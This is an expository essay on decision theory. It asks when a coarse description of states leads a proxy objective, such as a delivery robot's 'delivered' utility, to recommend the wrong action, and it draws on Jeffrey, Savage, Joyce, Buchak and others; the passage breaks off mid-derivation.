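# When a coarse description of states makes an AI objective recommend the wrong action

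## States, outcomes and what counts as a wrong recommendation

An AI system's objective is the quantity it acts to increase. Designers usually define it over a short list of situations. For a delivery robot, the list might be just "delivered" and "not delivered", with a number for each. Each item covers many more specific situations. For example, a parcel counts as "delivered" whether it arrives intact or in pieces. When these specific situations differ in value, the action that looks best on the short list can turn out worse than another once the difference is modeled. Decision theorists have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s, asking how finely to describe a choice before making it, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

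### Acts, states and expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, an institution, a machine) should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Decision theorists usually set out such a problem as a table. The rows are *acts*, the things the agent can do, and the columns are *states*, ways the world might be. Each entry is an *outcome*, what happens if the agent performs that act in that state. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives the example of choosing between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. The boat may or may not be seaworthy, so going to sea has two possible outcomes, with or without storm damage. Staying home means life as usual in either state.

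Each state in the table gets a *probability*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the agent is in that state. Each outcome gets a *utility*, a number that measures how good it is by the agent's own standards. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Thoma assigns a utility of 200 to the undamaged year afloat, 20 to the damaged one and 100 to the year at home. If the probability that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5, sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for staying, so the theory recommends sailing.

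The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way of measuring these utilities, which uses gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Cardiff most, and Bangkok somewhere in between. We offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller likes the lottery as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, but the gambles fix the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, and averages would be meaningless without that.

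In the boat example the choice has no effect on whether the boat is sound. Often an act does change how likely a state is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort for someone who will pass, and wasted effort for someone who will fail, so it is better not to study. The mistake is that studying raises the probability of passing. Each state therefore needs the probability it has if the agent performs the act in question:

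$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(S_i \text{ if } A)\,u(A \wedge S_i)$$

Philosophers disagree about whether that "if" should track evidence or causation. The two readings come apart only where an act is a sign of some state without bringing it about, and a route that shakes parcels really does cause the breakages. (Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, still the best known, requires states that the acts do not influence.)

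### Partitions and refinement

The states in a table must cover every possibility without overlapping. Such a division of the possibilities is a *partition*, and each group in it is a *cell*. Splitting a cell into smaller ones is *refinement*, and merging cells is *coarsening*. Bradley (2014) remarks in *Decision Theory* that one can always do either by adding detail to the description or removing it.

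London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give an example of how splitting a possibility can reveal differences in value. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange. Each sees two possibilities, sharing it or fighting over it, and rates them equal. Then they split "sharing", which each had given a single rating, according to who gets the fruit and who gets the rind. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the zest, so sharing is better for both than fighting if the arborist gets the fruit and the baker gets the rind, and worse for both if they get the opposite parts.

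A *coarse utility* is a utility function that gives one number to each cell, whatever happens inside it. Coarseness can be deliberate and harmless. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), a proposal for limiting how much an AI changes the world, divides the possible worlds into small cells and treats any two worlds in the same cell as equivalent. The description is meant to be just detailed enough that the AI could not make a large change without altering most of the details.

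Work on AI often describes the same ideas in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect a numerical *reward*. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given only the current state and action, and a reward for each state or state-action pair. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives chess as an easy case, because a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what the player wants. Where the goal is harder to express, designers settle for a *proxy*, a simplified reward or utility that the system optimises in place of the true one.

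### The delivery robot

A robot chooses between a fast delivery route and a slow one. Its proxy objective assigns a utility of 10 to "delivered" and 0 to "not delivered". The robot has a 0.95 probability of delivering by the fast route and 0.80 by the slow one, so the expected utilities are 9.5 and 8, and it takes the fast route.

Now split "delivered" into "nothing broken", which keeps its 10, and "something broken", which the designer would put at −20. Given that the parcel arrives, the probability of breakage is 0.4 on the fast route and 0.02 on the slow one. Multiplying through gives the probability of each finer cell:

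| Route | Nothing broken (10) | Something broken (−20) | Not delivered (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −1.9 |
| Slow | 0.784 | 0.016 | 0.20 | 7.52 |

The two routes have switched order. This is a *reversal*, in which the coarse model ranks one act above another and the refined model ranks them the other way round. The fast route now does worse than leaving the parcel at the depot, which would score 0. The coarse model's delivery probabilities were correct, but it gave the cell "delivered" a single value of 10. That cell is worth −2 on average when the robot has taken the fast route and 9.4 when it has taken the slow one, so no single value is correct for both.

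On the lottery test, a value of −20 means the designer would be indifferent between a parcel that never arrives and a gamble with a two in three chance of an intact delivery and a one in three chance of a broken one. That is a strong dislike of breakage, more suited to medicines than to socks, but the reversal does not depend on it. With the other figures fixed, the slow route comes out ahead whenever the designer values "something broken" below about 5.9. The fast route's breakage probability could also be lower. If the value of breakage stays at −20, the slow route comes out ahead whenever that probability is above about 0.07.

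### When a recommendation is wrong

A recommendation is *wrong* when the act that is best in the coarse model is not best in the refined one, judged by the utility that the designer would endorse in the refined model. The robot's fast route is a wrong recommendation even though 57 in 100 trips by that route end with an intact parcel, because the definition applies to the choice of route and not to how a particular trip turns out. A coarse model can also rank two acts in the wrong order without making a wrong recommendation. If the robot had a third route that was best in both models, the coarse model would correctly recommend it even if it ranked the other two in the wrong order.

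In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) uses Savage's terms to contrast the "small world" decisions that people face in real life with "grand world" decisions, whose outcomes are described in enough detail that act and state together settle everything the agent cares about. As Thoma sets it out, Joyce's standard for relying on a small-world model is that the agent has good reason to believe its solution would match the grand-world solution. The definition above depends only on whether the solutions match, so a designer can be fully justified in trusting a coarse model and still get the wrong route from it.

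Joyce also has a test for whether a description of an outcome leaves too much out. The description is underspecified if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. "Delivered" fails this test, but so does nearly every description. Thoma admits that the boat table is "hopelessly underspecified", since a year afloat with enough money is better than a year afloat without it. If relying on a description that fails the test made a recommendation wrong, almost every recommendation would be wrong.

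Bradley's notion of relevance is closer to what a designer needs. A feature is relevant to a decision when the choice of act is sensitive to the values one might reasonably give the feature. Whether to take an umbrella depends on the chance of rain, but not on the chance of a dust storm on Mars. Bradley's test and Joyce's give different answers if the robot's fast route breaks only 5% of the parcels it delivers. Breakage still makes a delivery worse, so "delivered" is still underspecified by Joyce's test. But the fast route scores about 8.1 against 7.52, so the coarse objective has picked the right act.

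### Whether there is a finer utility to appeal to

The definition assumes that there is some utility on the refined list for the designer to endorse, which may not be true. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent may find two options incomparable. In that case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry, there may be no precise utility function that represents the agent's evaluations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related complaint about AI research, that "human values" is notoriously imprecise and that the dominant practice of interpreting it as preferences, often called reward or utility, runs into technical and philosophical difficulties. A designer who has never thought about breakage may also have no view on it until somebody asks. London and Mohseni model agents who are unsure of their own values and clarify them by splitting coarse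 possibilities, as the arborist and the baker did.

Still, the definition does not require a complete and exact utility function. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth works with a "true" utility function but denies that anyone can write it down or that it has to be unique. Some of Neth's results need only an ordering of states from better to worse. An ordering is not enough for the robot, because expected utilities depend on how much better one state is than another, but a range of numbers can be enough. A popular proposal in philosophy represents unsettled desires with a set of utility functions. Suppose the designer cannot decide where "something broken" belongs between −20 and 5. Every function in that set ranks the slow route first, so the fast route is wrong despite the designer's indecision. If the range were 3 to 8, the functions would disagree, and the definition would not determine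 whether the fast route is wrong. That seems right, since the designer has not settled which route is better.

### Coarse objectives, coarse probabilities, coarse observations

In the robot's case, the objective is the coarse part. More data about the roads would not change the robot's choice. Even with an excellent model of the world that included the 40% breakage rate, it would take the fast route, because its objective assigns a broken parcel a value of 10.

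An agent's probabilities can be coarse even when its objective is correct. Suppose the robot has the full utility, including the −20, but uses a single breakage rate for both routes, such as 0.21, midway between the true rates. It then values a delivery by either route at 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 20 = 3.7. The total comes to about 3.5 for the fast route and about 3.0 for the slow one, so the robot makes the same mistake as before. A designer would not find the fault by examining the objective.

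What an agent can observe is a separate issue from whether its recommendation is wrong. Suppose two parcels in five hold glass, that glass always breaks on the fast route and one time in twenty on the slow one, and that nothing else ever breaks. These figures average out to the same 0.4 and 0.02 as before, provided parcels with glass are as likely to arrive as the others. A robot that cannot tell which parcels hold glass does best to take the slow route every time, for 7.52 a trip. A robot that can tell would send the glass slowly, for 6.8, and everything else fast, for 9.5, which averages 8.42. The first robot averages 0.9 less a trip because it cannot identify the glass, which a sensor would fix. Its recommendation is still not wrong in the sense defined, because the slow route is the better of the two for a robot that cannot tell the parcels apart.

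Van Roy points out that a real system receives observations rather than states, and has to construct its state from its previous state, its last action and its latest observation. The person whose preferences it is learning may track a different state, update it by a different rule, and attach rewards to that state. The system then has to work out which states the rewards belong to as well as how large they are. For example, if a customer rates each delivery by the condition of the vase inside, but the robot's states record only the address and the time, the ratings will seem random.

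## When a coarse utility still ranks actions correctly

The delivery robot took the wrong route because its objective gave every delivery a value of 10, while deliveries were really worth −2 on average by the fast route and 9.4 by the slow one. The robot could have kept its short list of situations and still chosen correctly. Using −2 and 9.4 in place of 10, it would score the fast route at 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9 and the slow route at 0.80 × 9.4 = 7.52. These scores match the detailed table, even though the robot does not distinguish broken parcels from intact ones. Expected utility can always be calculated from a coarse description in this way, provided each cell is given its correct average value for the action being scored.

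### Jeffrey's rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the relevant version of expected utility in *The Logic of Decision*, which appeared in 1965. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. Each proposition X has a *desirability*, des(X), which measures how much the agent would welcome the news that X is true. The rule for computing it, as Joyce presents it, is

$$\mathrm{des}(X)=\sum_i \mathrm{prob}(E_i\mid X)\,\mathrm{des}(X\wedge E_i)$$

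where the cells E₁, E₂ and so on can form any partition at all. If X is an act, the rule takes the desirability of doing X and ending up in each cell, and averages these using the probability of each cell given X.

The proof starts from possible worlds, which are descriptions so complete that they leave nothing open. The desirability of X is the average desirability of the worlds in which X is true:

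$$\mathrm{des}(X)=\sum_w \mathrm{prob}(w\mid X)\,\mathrm{des}(w)$$

Now sort the worlds into the cells of some partition. For a world w in cell Eᵢ, the probability of w given X equals the probability of the cell given X, times the probability of w given both X and the cell. Substituting this and adding up one cell at a time gives

$$\mathrm{des}(X)=\sum_i \mathrm{prob}(E_i\mid X)\sum_{w\in E_i}\mathrm{prob}(w\mid X\wedge E_i)\,\mathrm{des}(w)$$

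The inner sum is the average desirability of the worlds where X and Eᵢ are both true, which is des(X ∧ Eᵢ), so this is Jeffrey's rule. (Cells that X rules out have probability zero and drop out.) The argument holds wherever the boundaries between cells fall, so the rule is called *partition invariant*.

Even an awkward partition gives the same total. Suppose we divide the robot's possibilities into "something broken" and "nothing broken". On the fast route, the first cell has probability 0.38 and desirability −20. The second has probability 0.62 and an average desirability of about 9.19, because it combines intact deliveries worth 10 with a few undelivered parcels worth 0. The probability-weighted total is again −1.9.

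### Joyce's argument for partition invariance

Savage's equation for expected utility looks much like Jeffrey's:

$$U(A)=\sum_S \mathrm{prob}(S)\,u(A(S))$$

Here A(S) is the outcome of act A in state S. Joyce points out that this equation is sure to give the correct value only in a grand-world decision. Outcomes in a small world are described less fully. For example, "delivered" doesn't specify a parcel's condition. Savage's equation takes the utility of each outcome as given and doesn't average over the details that the description leaves out.

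Because people face only small-world decisions, a theory of rational choice without partition invariance cannot be applied to the decisions they really have. Joyce therefore concludes that partition invariance is not an "optional virtue" in such a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory gives another reason. A single decision has many accurate descriptions. If the best act changes from one description to the next, having the highest expected utility under some accurate description cannot make an act right, because too many acts would qualify.

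Both arguments concern what a theory of choice should be like, and they give less practical help to someone writing an objective. Jeffrey's rule guarantees that a correct coarse calculation exists, but it doesn't supply the numbers. To know that a fast delivery is worth −2 on average, a designer has to work through the breakages or estimate the average directly, perhaps by having customers rate a sample of fast deliveries. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) write in *Risk writ large* that we "just need to" set the utility of each coarse outcome to the weighted average of the finer ones, but for a designer who has never thought about breakage, finding that average is most of the work.

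### When one number can serve every act

A written objective assigns each cell E a number c(E) that stays the same whatever the system does. Jeffrey's rule instead uses des(A ∧ E), the average utility inside the cell *given the act* A. So a fixed number gives every act its correct value only if the average inside the cell does not vary with the act.

One number is enough to represent a cell's utility if everything inside the cell has equal utility, as with a win at chess for a player who cares only about the result. One number is also enough if every action produces the same distribution over the finer possibilities inside the cell. For example, suppose a delivery robot breaks parcels only at the depot, before it sets out. The same share of delivered parcels is then broken on either of two routes, so one number for "delivered" is correct for both.

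If everything in the cell has equal utility, the designer can value any one example and use that number. If only the distribution is the same, a single correct number still exists, but the designer has to know the distribution to find it. Suppose the depot breaks 40% of parcels. The correct number for "delivered" is then −2 on either route, so the fast route is worth −1.9, the slow route −1.6, and leaving the parcel where it is 0. If the designer pictures an intact parcel and writes 10, the robot will take the fast route, which is the worst of the three actions. If the depot breaks only 10%, the correct number is 7, and writing 10 does no harm, because any positive number ranks these three actions in the same order.

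The averages can also match by coincidence. Suppose an intact parcel is worth 10, a scratched one −5 and a smashed one −20. A route that scratches 20% of its deliveries and a route that smashes 10% of them both average 7, so the same number is correct for both. But the averages would no longer match if the designer changed the value of a scratched parcel even slightly, and nobody could detect that from the coarse list.

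### An objective that no number can repair

In the robot's original case, the average value of a delivery depends on the route, so no fixed number for a delivery gives both routes their correct values. But if those two routes are the only options, any negative number still produces the right choice. It ranks the slow route higher because the slow route delivers less often.

This trick fails once the robot can also do nothing, which counts as "not delivered" and has a value of 0. In the refined model, the slow route is still best at 7.52, followed by doing nothing at 0 and the fast route at −1.9. If the coarse model gives "delivered" a value of c, the fast route scores 0.95c, the slow route 0.80c and doing nothing 0. No value of c makes the slow route uniquely best, because the fast route scores highest when c is positive, doing nothing scores highest when c is negative, and all three tie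 when c is zero.

Changing the number for "not delivered" as well would not help. With only two cells, an act's score depends only on its probability of delivery, and it either rises or falls steadily with that probability. The highest-scoring act is therefore always the one with the highest or lowest probability of delivery, and the slow route is in between. A robot that takes the fast route on about 84% of its jobs and does nothing on the rest delivers 80% of its parcels, the same share as the slow route. Every objective defined on delivery alone therefore scores the two policies equally, although the mixed policy is really worth −1.6 a job and the slow route 7.52. For the objective to recommend the slow route, the designer has to change what it depends on, either by adding breakage or by letting the value of a delivery vary with the route.

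### A test for reversals

An objective can give every act the wrong value and still rank the acts correctly. To see when it does, define an act's *error* as its coarse score minus its true value. By Jeffrey's rule,

$$\mathrm{error}(A)=\sum_i \mathrm{prob}(E_i\mid A)\,\bigl[c(E_i)-\mathrm{des}(A\wedge E_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose act B is truly better than act A. The coarse objective ranks A above B exactly when

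$$\mathrm{error}(A)-\mathrm{error}(B) > \mathrm{des}(B)-\mathrm{des}(A)$$

A reversal happens when the difference between the two errors is larger than the true gap between the acts. The objective overvalues the fast route by 9.5 − (−1.9) = 11.4 and the slow route by 8 − 7.52 = 0.48. The errors differ by 10.92 and the true gap is only 9.42, so the objective ranks the fast route above the slow one.

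Whether errors change the ranking depends on how much they differ between the routes, not on their size alone. An objective that overvalued both routes by 1,000 would still rank them correctly, but if the routes were nearly tied, an error of 0.1 on just one of them could reverse their order.

A designer seldom knows the true gap but can read the coarse gap off the model, and the same inequality can be written in terms of the coarse gap. If the coarse objective ranks A above B, it reverses the true ranking exactly when the errors differ by more than the coarse scores do. The robot's coarse scores are 9.5 and 8, a gap of 1.5, and the errors differ by far more than that.

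This version of the test can show that an objective ranks actions correctly even when the designer has limited information. Suppose the designer doesn't know the breakage rate on either route but is sure that neither exceeds 5%. The average value of a delivery must then be between 8.5 and 10. The objective values every delivery at 10, so it overvalues the fast route by at most 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425 and cannot undervalue the slow route. The errors therefore differ by at most 1.425, which is less than the objective's 1.5 margin between the routes, so the fast route is better. The designer can keep the coarse objective without measuring anything else. With a ceiling of 6%, the test no longer guarantees that the fast route is better, though the ranking might still be correct.

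### Acts that influence the coarse states

Jeffrey's rule weights each cell by its probability *given the act*, and the results so far depend on this weighting. Dominance, another popular way of comparing acts, doesn't use probabilities. An act *dominates* another if it does better in every state, and choosing the dominating act seems obviously right.

Suppose the fast route also saves fuel worth 1 unit. In a table with columns for "nothing broken", "something broken" and "not delivered", the fast route now scores 11, −19 and 1, and the slow route scores 10, −20 and 0. The fast route is better by 1 in every column, but its expected utility is −0.9, compared with 7.52 for the slow route. Comparing the routes column by column misses the effect of the route on which column the robot ends up in, just as the student who decided not to study ignored the effect of studying on the chance of passing.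 The table is already fully detailed, so refining it would not expose the mistake.

Whether one act dominates another can also depend on the choice of columns. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The entry on causal decision theory sets out two tables for this choice, both accurate. If the columns are the two possible predictions, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each. If the columns are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", neither act dominates, because taking one box is better in the first column ($1 million against $1,000) and taking both is better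 in the second ($1,001,000 against nothing).

Causal decision theorists hold that the agent should take both boxes, since the money is already in place and the choice cannot move it. They therefore want probabilities that reflect what an act brings about and ignore what it merely indicates. One way to get them is to use states that the act cannot influence, and to weight each state by its plain probability:

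$$U(A)=\sum_i \mathrm{prob}(K_i)\,\mathrm{des}(A\wedge K_i)$$

This formula is not partition invariant, and the philosopher David Lewis noticed that it can fail badly when each state groups together worlds of equal utility. The utility of a state is then the same whichever act the agent performs, and so are the weights, so every act gets the same score. The robot's detailed table has this structure, with cells worth 10, −20 and 0. If the robot starts out equally likely to take either route, the plain probabilities of those cells are 0.677, 0.198 and 0.125, and both routes score 2.81. Cells of equal utility were ideal for a fixed objective only because their probabilities depended on the act, so using plain probabilities makes the calculation useless for choosing a route.

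Lewis's remedy was to allow only certain partitions. Each state in his theory is a *dependency hypothesis*, a maximally specific account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. The philosopher Brian Skyrms instead used full specifications of the factors outside the agent's influence as states. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow says that a dependency hypothesis lists the objective chances that each available act would produce. A robot that is certain of its breakage and delivery rates has just one such hypothesis, under which the routes are worth −1.9 and 7.52. Gallow also proves that two partitions of this kind give each act the same value when one refines the other, as long as both fix the chances given the act and the agent has no special evidence about how those chances will turn out.

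Joyce thinks causal decision theorists don't need the restriction. Joyce's version replaces the probability given the act with a probability function, probᴬ, that describes what the agent expects would happen if act A were performed. To get probᴬ, the probability of each world in which the agent does something else is moved to the most similar worlds in which the agent does A. The value of an act together with a cell is then the average over the worlds in the cell, weighted by probᴬ. Because probᴬ is a probability function, the short proof above applies unchanged to any partition. With either probability, the right number for a cell is an average that may vary with the act, so the condition on a fixed objective is the same.

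### Objectives that weigh risk

The proof of Jeffrey's rule works because an average of averages, with the right weights, equals the overall average. Rules that do something other than average don't have this guarantee. The one philosophers discuss most is *risk-weighted expected utility*, which Lara Buchak developed in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) for agents who care more about how badly things might go than ordinary expected utility allows.

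Under Buchak's rule, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome, which is the least the agent can get, plus a weighted amount for each step up in utility to a better outcome. Ordinary expected utility multiplies the size of each step by the probability p of doing at least that well, whereas Buchak's rule multiplies it by r(p), where the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p², a common example in this literature, chances of improvement count for less than they do under expected utility.

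Take an even gamble between 0 and 10. It is worth 0 + (0.5)² × 10 = 2.5, where expected utility would put it at 5. Now take a larger gamble, with a half chance of playing that first gamble and a half chance of 10 outright. A coarse model might list its outcomes as "play the gamble", valued at 2.5, and "get 10". The value is then

$$2.5+(0.5)^2\times(10-2.5)=4.375$$

In full detail, the larger gamble has a 0.25 chance of 0 and a 0.75 chance of 10, so it is worth

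$$0+(0.75)^2\times 10=5.625$$

An agent offered a sure 5 instead would accept it in the coarse model and refuse it in the detailed one. The agent has the probabilities right, and the rule itself assigns a value of 2.5 to the first gamble on its own.

No other fixed value for the cell "play the gamble" would work in every case either. The coarse calculation comes to 5.625 only if the cell has a value of about 4.17, but if the other half of the larger gamble paid 0 instead of 10, the correct value would be 2.5. The odds inside the cell are even in both cases, so having every act produce the same distribution within the cell is not enough here. Equal utility within each cell is still enough, because merging such outcomes does not change the risks.

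In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) accepts that a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed utility, so the rule applies only to final outcomes, which the agent values for their own sake. An agent who follows the rule needs to know more before deciding. Buchak counts this in the theory's favour, arguing that the extra facts are the ones that ultimately matter.

Thoma and Weisberg argue that the restriction to final outcomes removes much of the reason for adopting Buchak's theory. The best-known support for the theory comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This combination violates expected utility theory, but Buchak's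 rule allows it. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², the sure $1 million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.9901. In the second pair, the chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the chance of $1 million scores 0.0121.

The winner of $1 million may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, so the prize is not a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of ways that life might turn out, centred on the prize's utility and with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sure million then scores about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so refining the outcomes causes a reversal and the rule recommends the gamble. With that spread, none of the other powers of p they tried in place of p² produced both of the usual preferences. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 did. But a curve that narrow implies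 odds of less than one in 10²² that bad luck would cancel out the benefit of the million, which Thoma and Weisberg find absurd.

Buchak replies with a different model, in which $5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million. The curves are skewed, so that a millionaire has a small chance of a poor life and someone without the money has a small chance of a splendid one. This model restores the usual preferences at a spread that Buchak gives as 0.17. However, that figure is the skewed curve's scale parameter. Its standard deviation is about 0.106, barely above the 0.1 that Buchak had agreed was too small.

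Buchak's other reply, which is more persuasive, is that people who answer Allais's question are taking part in a thought experiment and treat the money as a stand-in for something good in itself. For them the simple table is the grand world, and risk-weighted utility describes how they reason about it. This defends the theory as an account of an idealised choice, but it does little for someone with a real million at stake, for whom every outcome is a further gamble. Buchak has noted that, on plausible assumptions, risk-weighted and ordinary expected utility recommend nearly the same acts when outcomes are described in full. Thoma and Weisberg infer that anyone who has to work with a small-world table should use ordinary expected utility, because it gives the same answer in the small world as in the grand one, and that answer will be close to the one risk-weighted utility would give in the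 grand world.

### Which simplifications a risk-weighted objective allows

In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) objects that risk-weighted agents can end up following a plan that does worse than some available alternative however things turn out. Briggs's more practical objection is that these agents lose the usual means of simplifying a decision. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that they lose only part of it. An agent can still merge a group of states if no state outside the group falls strictly between its best and worst in value.

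In Briggs's example, a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed state is worse than every uncursed one, since the cursed states have utilities from −50 to −30 and the uncursed states have utilities from 10 to 30. An agent can therefore group the states into "cursed" and "not cursed" and think about each group separately. Grouping them by topping does not work, because each group would contain some of the worst states and some of the best.

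The even gamble on 0 or 10 above needed a value of about 4.17 when the alternative was 10. It needs the same value when the alternative is 20, or anything else that is at least 10, as long as the probabilities stay at one half. So a designer could write one number for that cell and reuse it across all such acts. The number fails once the alternative is worse than 10. Buchak admits that this restriction makes simplifying harder, but suggests that it may steer people towards sensible groupings, since the curse deserves more thought than the topping when a yogurt might be cursed.

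A related problem arises even when all the options are equally good. *Betweenness* is the principle that an agent who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss that selects one of them. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) defends it as a requirement of rationality and points out that Buchak's theory violates it. With r(p) = p², a sure 2.5 and the even gamble on 0 or 10 are equally good. A fair coin toss between the two is worth only 1.875, because the rule is applied to the toss's final outcomes, which are riskier than the sure 2.5. A coarse model with a single cell for "one of the two options worth 2.5" would value the toss at 2.5.

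### Objectives that guard against the worst case

An even more cautious objective, the *maximin* rule, ignores probabilities and ranks each act by its worst possible result. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (Piermont and Pivato, 2024) studies a version of this rule for agents who choose between descriptions. A person might prefer "a banana" to "an apple" but change their mind on hearing that the apple is a crisp Gala and the banana is over-ripe and dented. A cautious agent guards against this by ranking each description by the worst thing that fits it. People negotiating a contract often read it this way, looking for how the other side could use each clause against them.

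Piermont and Pivato show that two conditions on an agent's preferences are together equivalent to this kind of caution. The first is that a more specific description is never worse than the less specific one it refines. The second is that if two descriptions are each strictly better than a third, then "one or the other of the two" is also strictly better than the third. An agent who averages breaks the first condition, because it values "delivered by the fast route" at −2 but the more specific "delivered by the fast route and broken" at −20.

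Worst cases, like averages, can be combined across cells, since the worst of the cells' worst cases is the worst case overall. If each cell is valued at its worst case, "delivered" is worth −20, the value of a broken delivery. Both of the robot's routes can break a parcel, so both score −20 in the coarse and refined models, and the robot does nothing in either. The models agree, but the designer would reject their answer because the rule ignores the fact that the slow route breaks only 2% of the parcels it delivers.

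The models can also disagree. Suppose the robot has a third route that always delivers and never breaks anything. In the refined model, this route guarantees 10 and is the best choice. In the coarse model, it leads to "delivered", which still has a value of −20, so the robot again does nothing. A fixed worst-case value is exact only if the worst outcome in the cell is possible under every act that leads there. Otherwise, the coarse score can be lower than what the act guarantees but never higher, so a designer who relies on it may miss a good option but will not get a result worse than the score. This holds only if the designer has thought of the worst case, and one who had never considered breakage would not have assigned −20.

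The robot's original 10 is the value of the best outcome that "delivered" can mean. Piermont and Pivato remark that ranking descriptions by their best case makes sense for an agent who expects to choose the particular outcome later, or expects an ally to choose it. A designer who writes 10 for "delivered" is in effect trusting the robot, as that ally, to pick the intact delivery over the broken one. But the robot uses the same list as the objective, and both deliveries are worth 10 on that list.

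## Savage's small worlds and outcomes treated as constant

An objective that gives every delivery a value of 10 treats "delivered" as equally good in all circumstances. Savage's theory treats every outcome this way. It derives an agent's probabilities and utilities together from the agent's choices among bets, which requires prizes whose value stays fixed. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed what happens when the prizes only seem fixed. The utilities are still correct, but the probabilities can be wrong, and the agent's choices may not reveal the error. This does no harm as long as the agent uses those utilities with those probabilities. But if a designer keeps the utilities and takes the probabilities from somewhere else, the combination can recommend the wrong action.

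### How Savage builds a small world

Savage's first example of a decision is about making an omelette. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and the cook has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. The example has two states, "good" and "rotten", and outcomes such as "five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash".

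The cook might not know whether one rotten egg would ruin a six-egg omelette, in which case the act and the state do not determine the outcome. Savage's solution is to split each state in two according to the answer, which makes four states. He thought this kind of repair would always work. Taken to its limit, though, it would leave each person with a single enormous decision about how to live, with every contingency planned for in advance. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess so thoroughly. Instead, they restrict their attention to a world small enough to plan for. Savage could give no general rule for choosing such a *small world*, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

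Later in the book he describes how a small world relates to the *grand world*, the fully detailed one. Jones can spend $1,000 on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. Owning the convertible is a gamble on how Jones's life will go, though the choice looks like one among three certain outcomes. The convertible is fragile, and Jones will be glad of it only if a long holiday somewhere warm and scenic goes ahead. Jones would regret buying either car if illness in the family caused a financial emergency, and would be pleased with either if prices rose sharply.

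In Savage's construction, a small-world state is a set of grand-world states, one cell of a partition. A small-world outcome is a grand-world *act*, which may have a different value in each grand-world state. Suppose a raffle ticket wins the convertible if the number drawn is even. To find the ticket's value in a grand-world state, we check whether the number is even in that state. If it is, we look up the value of owning the convertible there, which may depend on whether that state includes the holiday.

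In *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, Drechsler (2012) calls it "option uncertainty" when an agent cannot assign a unique outcome to each state, and argues that this is incompatible with Savage's theory for small worlds. Savage tries to accommodate it by treating the uncertain result as if it were a single prize.

### When the small world gives the wrong probabilities

Savage's theory has seven postulates about preferences. An agent whose preferences satisfy them always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The two postulates that matter most here involve *constant acts*, which yield the same outcome in every state.

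The third postulate requires that learning about an event never reverses a preference between two outcomes. Savage gives the example of a person who can buy either a tennis racket or a bathing suit before a picnic. The person prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage concludes that the outcomes should be experiences, such as a swim with friends, rather than owning a racket or a suit. The fourth postulate requires that the prize does not affect which event an agent would rather bet on. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow to win a car must also prefer to bet on rain to win a bicycle.

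Neither postulate rules out a prize that is always desirable but is worth *more* in some states than in others. Suppose the grand world has probabilities P, and someone applies Savage's theorem to a small world inside it. Let g be a worse prize and h a better one. Savage shows that the small world assigns a cell B the probability

$$Q(B)=P(B)\,\frac{E(h-g\mid B)}{E(h-g)}$$

where E is an average taken with the grand-world probabilities. The true probability is multiplied by the advantage of h over g inside the cell, relative to its advantage overall.

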